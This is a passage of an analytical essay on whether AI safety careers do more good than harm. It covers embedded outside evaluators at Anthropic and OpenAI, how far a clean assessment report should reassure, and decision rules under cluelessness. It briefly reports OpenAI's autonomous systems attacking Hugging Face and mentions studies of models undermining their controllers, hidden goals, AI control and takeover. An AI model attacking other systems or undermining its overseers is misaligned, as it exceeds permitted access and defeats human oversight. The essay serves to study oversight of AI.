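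Other critics go further and say that warnings of extinction are advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Loi and colleagues make the weaker claim that the warnings are convenient for business, because companies keep their profits if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

This complaint leaves out what governments might do in the meantime. The waiting periods in Amodei's proposed law would cost companies money well before any catastrophe, and fear of catastrophe is the main reason people propose them. People who demand a halt also don't treat superintelligence as inevitable. The complaint fits best when a company warns of extinction and then says it has to build the technology first.

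Loi and colleagues also point to political influence. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed someone with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows the funder had access, but Loi and colleagues don't name a law that changed as a result. Their complaint also applies to independent researchers, so leaving an AI company for a university wouldn't answer it.

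### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In his 12 September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Weeks earlier, news had emerged that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concludes that outside evaluators need the access an employee has for their testing to be useful.

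Anthropic has given six people from METR desks, equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It can require some redactions but can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

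OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for METR and for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

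| Assessor | What it can examine | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and models, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, with six people for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
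| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities, but only within the agreed access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. But he thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

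The terms do protect the assessors in some ways. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of the access it asked for and didn't get, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how such terms can operate. Anthropic could redact anything in the November assessment that wasn't already public, and it redacted a lot. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers how much those conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. So readers may have to take more on trust when assessors are shown more evidence.

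That makes METR's independence important. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders with a reported conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than the operational part, since Anthropic decides what METR can see.

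Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics attack evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement.

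Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have legal authority, and the bank can't remove them. METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing anything, but it can check what the company says about itself by contradicting it in public, as it did over the August risk report. OpenAI's new assessors haven't published their findings yet, so it is too early to say whether they provide the same check.

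### What a clean report is worth

An assessment becomes an endorsement when it reassures people more than the evidence justifies. Suppose a study exposes 30% of unsafe systems and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing wrong with the system from the earlier example, which had a 20% chance of being unsafe, that chance falls only to 14.9%. It falls less if the company can suppress some findings without readers knowing.

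| What the assessors can publish | Chance the system is unsafe after a clean report |
|---|---|
| Everything they find | 14.9% |
| Half of what they find | 17.5% |
| Nothing about this system | 20% |

The last row applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Transluce may study but not report on. If a lawmaker reads a clean report, concludes that the chance is 5% and abandons a bill, the report has done the kind of damage critics fear, even if every sentence in it is true.

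Assessors can limit that damage by telling readers what the company removed, so that a report with an important gap doesn't pass as a clean one. The right to do this may matter more than slightly wider access to the company's files. Assessors can also avoid terms that overstate what their work can show. Writing for herself rather than for METR, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people already talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, although there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. AI assessors still have to work out what to measure, without the kind of rules that financial auditors have developed over generations.

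## Deciding when the good and the harm cannot be weighed

Nobody has measured how often safety work causes a catastrophe by speeding up AI, making people complacent or signaling approval of a company. In the running example, the chance of averting a catastrophe was 10 in a million and the chance of causing one was 4 in a million. Suppose someone can only narrow the chance of averting one to between 5 and 15 in a million, and the chance of causing one to between 2 and 20 in a million.

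| Estimate | Averts (in a million) | Causes (in a million) | Net | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 15 | 2 | +13 | 104,000 |
| Running example | 10 | 4 | +6 | 48,000 |
| Middle of both ranges | 10 | 11 | −1 | −8,000 |
| Least favourable | 5 | 20 | −15 | −120,000 |

If the work could do no harm, such a wide range would hardly matter. Even a 5 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe saves 40,000 expected lives, 200 times as many as the career in global health. The possibility of harm makes the range matter, because the net effect is then the difference between two small numbers that nobody knows well. It is like working out a captain's weight by weighing the ship with and without the captain on board, when a slight error in either reading can be larger than the weight being measured.

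People with a lot of influence have this problem too, but they can sometimes see the results of their decisions and change course. Someone with little influence has to judge by reasoning alone whether they are helping.

### Unknown effects that cancel and those that don't

In philosophy, cluelessness means being unable to say, even as a best guess, whether an act does more good than harm. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of you, and then other people, by a few seconds. If some of those people conceive a child that day, the delay will probably change which child they have. Everything that child does will then be partly a result of your help, and one of the child's descendants might be a murderous dictator.

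These effects don't fade with time, and they don't actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average. That could easily outweigh the good you did the old lady, so the chance that the world will be better because you stopped is close to 50%.

But the unknown effects do cancel in expected value. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. The philosopher James Lenman objects that the argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. That principle can contradict itself. Suppose you know nothing about the next book somebody will take from a shelf. The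 chance that its cover is red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you list ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle can fail for book covers and still hold for stories that mirror each other exactly.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when you have specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is giving away bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign donors who pay for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments don't mirror each other, so nobody can assume they cancel out. The benefit of the career in global health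 is therefore less certain than the figure of 200 lives makes it seem.

AI safety work has the same structure. A method for detecting deception might expose a dangerous system, or it might lead a company to release one. There is no matching way for the method's absence to lead the company to release the system.

Greaves is unsure how much this should trouble anyone. People face conflicting reasons of this kind when choosing a job or deciding whether to have children, and governments face them when considering war. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Greaves concludes that the special unease about doing good either is excessive or has some other source.

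### DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgement

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Greaves's paper, draws a more radical conclusion. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers people who want to do what is best for everyone, counting all effects for all time. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, you need a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
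2. If your picture of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason.
3. Everybody's picture is currently that coarse, whichever two acts they compare.

Nobody is therefore justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds. People can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

"Coarse" here means that a single description covers very different futures. A misaligned AI that takes over might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the resources. There are also possibilities nobody has thought of yet, and DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume they cancel out. Discovering a new way for a project to backfire should change our view of what else we may have missed, but it is unclear by how much.

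DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, works through an example about AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. The figures are invented and describe a project with far more influence than one career. The table lists futures that the project makes more or less likely, and its last two columns give two opinions about how good each would be.

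| Who shapes the future | Change in probability (points) | Value, opinion A | Value, opinion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the project** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The two opinions differ only about how good a future under benevolent humans would be, yet the project is worthwhile according to one and harmful according to the other. DiGiovanni thinks choosing between such opinions, or averaging them, would be arbitrary.

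The ranges for the AI career show how an average can depend on an arbitrary choice. If you treat every number in each range as equally likely, the average chance of averting a catastrophe is 10 in a million and the average chance of causing one is 11 in a million, so the career loses 8,000 lives in expectation. When you don't know how large something is, it can seem just as natural to treat every doubling as equally likely, so that 2 to 4 is as probable as 10 to 20. The averages are then 9.1 and 7.8 in a million, and the career saves about 10,000 lives in expectation. Both methods seem neutral, and the evidence doesn't favour either.

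Some critics reply that good forecasters beat chance on difficult political questions, so their guesses about AI should be worth something. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but points out that nobody has checked such guesses against effects on the far future, and that people who try to improve the far future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. Other critics note that people manage everyday decisions with coarse models. DiGiovanni answers that everyday choices seldom depend on how you fill in the missing details, whereas the decision about whether to try to steer AI does.

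The argument is much weaker for someone with narrower aims. Opinion B holds only if a future shaped by rogue AI is better than one shaped by benevolent humans. That may be arguable over billions of years, but a person who mainly wants the people alive today to survive has good reason to reject it.

### Loss of control and concentration of power

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, takes a similar view of the long run in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview published in October 2025. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some safety projects have a 60% chance of looking beneficial in 20 to 50 years, if they matter at all. Karnofsky found that reasonable for modest aims, but put the chance of improving the next several billion years only slightly above 50%. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake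 in the company, so his enthusiasm for working there calls for caution, but these ties give him no obvious reason to exaggerate the chance that the work does harm.

He is more confident about the field as a whole. Suppose each person's work has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the results are independent, 1,000 people together have about a 73% chance of doing more good than harm, and 10,000 people have about a 98% chance. But if they all rely on the same mistaken idea, adding people only increases the mistake's effects.

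Karnofsky fears both an AI takeover and a takeover by the wrong people, and one of his main reasons for doubt is that reducing one danger can increase the other. A method that makes AI obey its owners, for example, also makes it more useful to an owner who wants to seize power. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described such an outcome as a small elite gaining effective control over the world's political and economic decisions. Hadshar warned that this could happen gradually, without a coup.

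Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, discussed the same conflict with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Having fewer AI developers makes it easier for them to agree on precautions and for governments to regulate them. But it also leaves a powerful technology in few hands, and Toner said that small, very powerful groups have usually been bad for everyone else. Toner doesn't think spreading AI as widely as possible is the answer either, and hopes for a middle way but doesn't claim to know what it is.

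In that interview, Wiblin noted that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose a law allowing only two companies to build the most advanced AI would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth but add one percentage point to the risk of a lasting seizure of power. For simplicity, suppose also that the two outcomes are equally bad.

| Your estimate of the risk of losing control | Risk the law removes (points) | Risk it adds (points) | Effect on total risk |
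|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 | Rises by 0.98 points |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | Falls by 1 point |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | Falls by 9 points |

Two people with estimates at opposite ends of the table agree about everything the law would do, yet one should campaign for it and the other against it. If they are equally persuasive, their efforts will cancel out. Karnofsky thinks this happens more in AI than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. He adds that almost any AI policy centralises or decentralises power, and that even technical research affects policy by changing what lawmakers think is possible.

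### Four ways to choose

You can represent deep uncertainty with imprecise probabilities. This means using a set of probabilities, such as every figure from 2 to 20 in a million, instead of a single one. You then need a rule for choosing between acts when the best act depends on which figure you use. Here is what four rules imply for the AI career, which might lose 120,000 expected lives or save 104,000, and the global health career, which is counted as saving 200 for certain.

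| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Act on a best guess, with every number equally likely | Global health |
| Act on a best guess, with every doubling equally likely | AI safety |
| Accept any option that no other option beats under every estimate | Either |
| Guard against the worst case | Global health |
| Set aside effects you can't judge | Global health, if you treat the AI career's net effect as a single effect |

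People who favour a best guess argue that everyone has to choose something, so they may as well use the most accurate number they can produce. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give you a reason to prefer one option. If you toss a coin between two doors, you still go through one of them, but you haven't learned which is better. A best guess is useful in practice because you can write it down, show how you reached it and revise it. It is most misleading when somebody reports the estimate of 10,000 lives and leaves out the equally reasonable method that gave minus 8,000.

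You could instead accept any option that no single alternative beats under every estimate. The AI career does better than global health under the favourable estimates and worse under the unfavourable ones, so both are acceptable. Doing nothing isn't acceptable, because global health beats it under every estimate. As DiGiovanni points out, this means that an act that is certain to be better than nothing isn't necessarily better than an act that might do harm.

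The main objection is that this rule permits too much. It would also allow a career whose net effect ranged from minus 1,000 in a million to plus 0.1 in a million, because the top of that range is worth 800 lives, which is more than 200. It can even allow a series of choices that ends in a certain loss. Somebody could leave a global health job that saves 200 lives for the AI career, then leave that for another global health job that saves only 190. The rule allows each move, but the person ends up saving ten fewer lives. DiGiovanni answers that this objection assumes each choice should ignore earlier choices. A person who remembers turning down the better job can refuse the worse one.

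Greaves also considers a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative beats it under any estimate. Neither career meets this rule, so every choice is wrong. Greaves finds another view more promising, that there is no fact about which choice is permissible. This would explain why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but it doesn't help anyone make them. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, another forum post, suggests that people could use less demanding rules, under which one option can be better than another to a degree.

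Guarding against the worst case means choosing the option whose least favourable estimate is best. That rules out the AI career, since no other option in the table could lose 120,000 lives. But this rule depends only on the bottom of each range, so the AI career would still be ruled out if its most favourable estimate were 15,000 in a million instead of 15. The global health career also has a worst case once you count its effects on population and politics, and nobody knows how bad that is.

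Doing nothing is also a choice with unknown effects. If you turn down a job in AI safety, a more careless person may take it, or nobody may do the work. Doing nothing scores zero in these comparisons, but it leaves the baseline risk of 10% in place. Persuading a friend to leave AI safety for global health doesn't avoid the uncertainty either. If the friend's work has the same range of possible effects as yours, your advice could save 120,200 expected lives or lose 103,800.

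The last rule is to set aside effects whose direction you can't judge and choose by what remains. If you apply it to the AI career as a whole, none of that career's effects remain, so the 200 lives decide the matter. DiGiovanni says that people who reason this way should arguably concentrate on problems with nearer and clearer effects. But the result depends on which effects you group together. Suppose you set aside only the career's influence on politics, and the remaining effects avert a catastrophe in 5 to 15 cases in a million and cause a catastrophe in 2 to 4. The net effect is then to avert a catastrophe in 1 to 13 cases in a million, which makes the AI career easily the better choice. Unless there is a good reason to prefer one grouping, the rule only moves the arbitrary step to an earlier stage.

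### Acts that people can reverse

Some practical advice is useful even if people never agree on a rule. One suggestion is to prefer acts that you can undo. Suppose a ten-year job is equally likely to have a total effect of plus 13 or minus 15 in a million, spread evenly over the years. Committing to all ten years has an average effect of minus 1. If you would find out after a year that the work was harmful, and leave, the average is:

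*0.5 × 13 − 0.5 × 1.5 = +5.75 in a million*

You don't need to be very good at noticing harm for this to help. Even a 25% chance of noticing it brings the average to about plus 0.7, and the job breaks even at about 15%. The calculation relies on a best guess that good and harm are equally likely, so somebody who rejects best guesses altogether won't accept it.

Nobody can see a change of a few in a million directly, so you would have to decide in advance what to watch for. A researcher might resolve to leave if the company used their work mainly to speed up its products, or if managers repeatedly overruled the safety staff. But leaving a job doesn't undo everything, because other people will keep using a method you have published, and a company you have founded can continue without you.

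Reversibility is also a popular goal in policy. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that people could develop policies for both centralising and spreading out AI, and choose between them once it was clearer which danger was greater. Karnofsky objected that giving a government more options is "not a neutral intervention", because nobody knows who will be in power or how they will use those options.

Suppose a law that lets a government halt the training of powerful AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if careful leaders inherit the power, and raise it by 3 if reckless leaders use it to crush rivals. The law is worth having only if the chance of careful leaders is above 60%. Requiring a court's approval or setting an expiry date could reduce the possible harm, but could also delay a halt in an emergency. Not having the law also carries a risk, because a careful government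 might be unable to act on a clear warning.

### Gathering information

When you don't know whether a career would do good or harm overall, it makes sense to learn more before committing yourself. Here it is more useful to investigate the harm, although people who plan careers in AI safety usually ask how much good they might do. Even if you knew the exact chance that the career would avert a catastrophe, you wouldn't know whether to take it, because any figure from 5 to 15 lies inside the range for causing one. Knowing the exact chance of causing a catastrophe would settle the matter if that chance were below 5 or above 15.

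Toner wants governments to invest in the science of AI, meaning research into how systems generalise from their training and when they will fail. She distinguishes this from the engineering that makes AI more capable, though some findings would probably help engineers too. DiGiovanni suggests studying which forecasting methods work in fields where new considerations have often reversed people's conclusions. This would directly test whether we should trust anyone's guesses about the far future.

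But waiting and learning can fail. DiGiovanni describes somebody who spends years looking for a project that is certain to do good, and finds one. If that project isn't clearly better than what they would otherwise have done, the search gives them no reason to be glad they waited. And if AI advances quickly, it may be too late to act on what they learned.

### Acts that help under many views

A third approach is to look for measures that people with very different estimates of the risks could support. Wiblin's best example is research on detecting hidden goals in AI systems. These methods might reveal both a goal that an AI acquired by accident and a secret loyalty that somebody planted in order to seize power. Someone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 0.1% could therefore support this work as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

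Toner recommends more disclosure by AI companies, better public understanding of AI, more technical experts in government, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. She argues that efforts to keep a dangerous capability from spreading will eventually fail, because the computing power needed to match a given AI system falls quickly after somebody first builds it. Such efforts would also require intrusive monitoring of ordinary people. She calls the time before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and would use it to prepare. Wiblin replied that the preparations might be too difficult, especially against engineered pandemics. Toner accepted that the buffer could be too short, and said the idea addresses misuse by people more than misaligned AI.

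Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that no single branch can use it to dominate the others. This spreads power within a government without adding new developers, which avoids part of the conflict between the two dangers.

None of these measures is certain to help. Rivals can learn from disclosures how to build stronger systems, and officials who understand AI can abuse it more effectively. In *Quotes*, a collection about how AI safety work can backfire, DiGiovanni adds that even a project with none of the known faults may have undiscovered ones. Requiring a measure to do good under every conceivable estimate would probably rule out every measure.

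A more modest standard is that the worst plausible harm must be smaller than the smallest plausible benefit. Suppose a defensive project has a 3 to 6 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 0.5 to 2 in a million chance of causing one. On balance it reduces the risk by 1 to 5.5 in a million, so it saves at least 8,000 expected lives, forty times as many as the career in global health. The original AI career could do more than twice as much good, but only the defensive project does good at both ends of its range. Before relying on those figures, a person would need some evidence that the chance of harm stays below 2 in a million, such as a record of similar work that was of little use to competitors.
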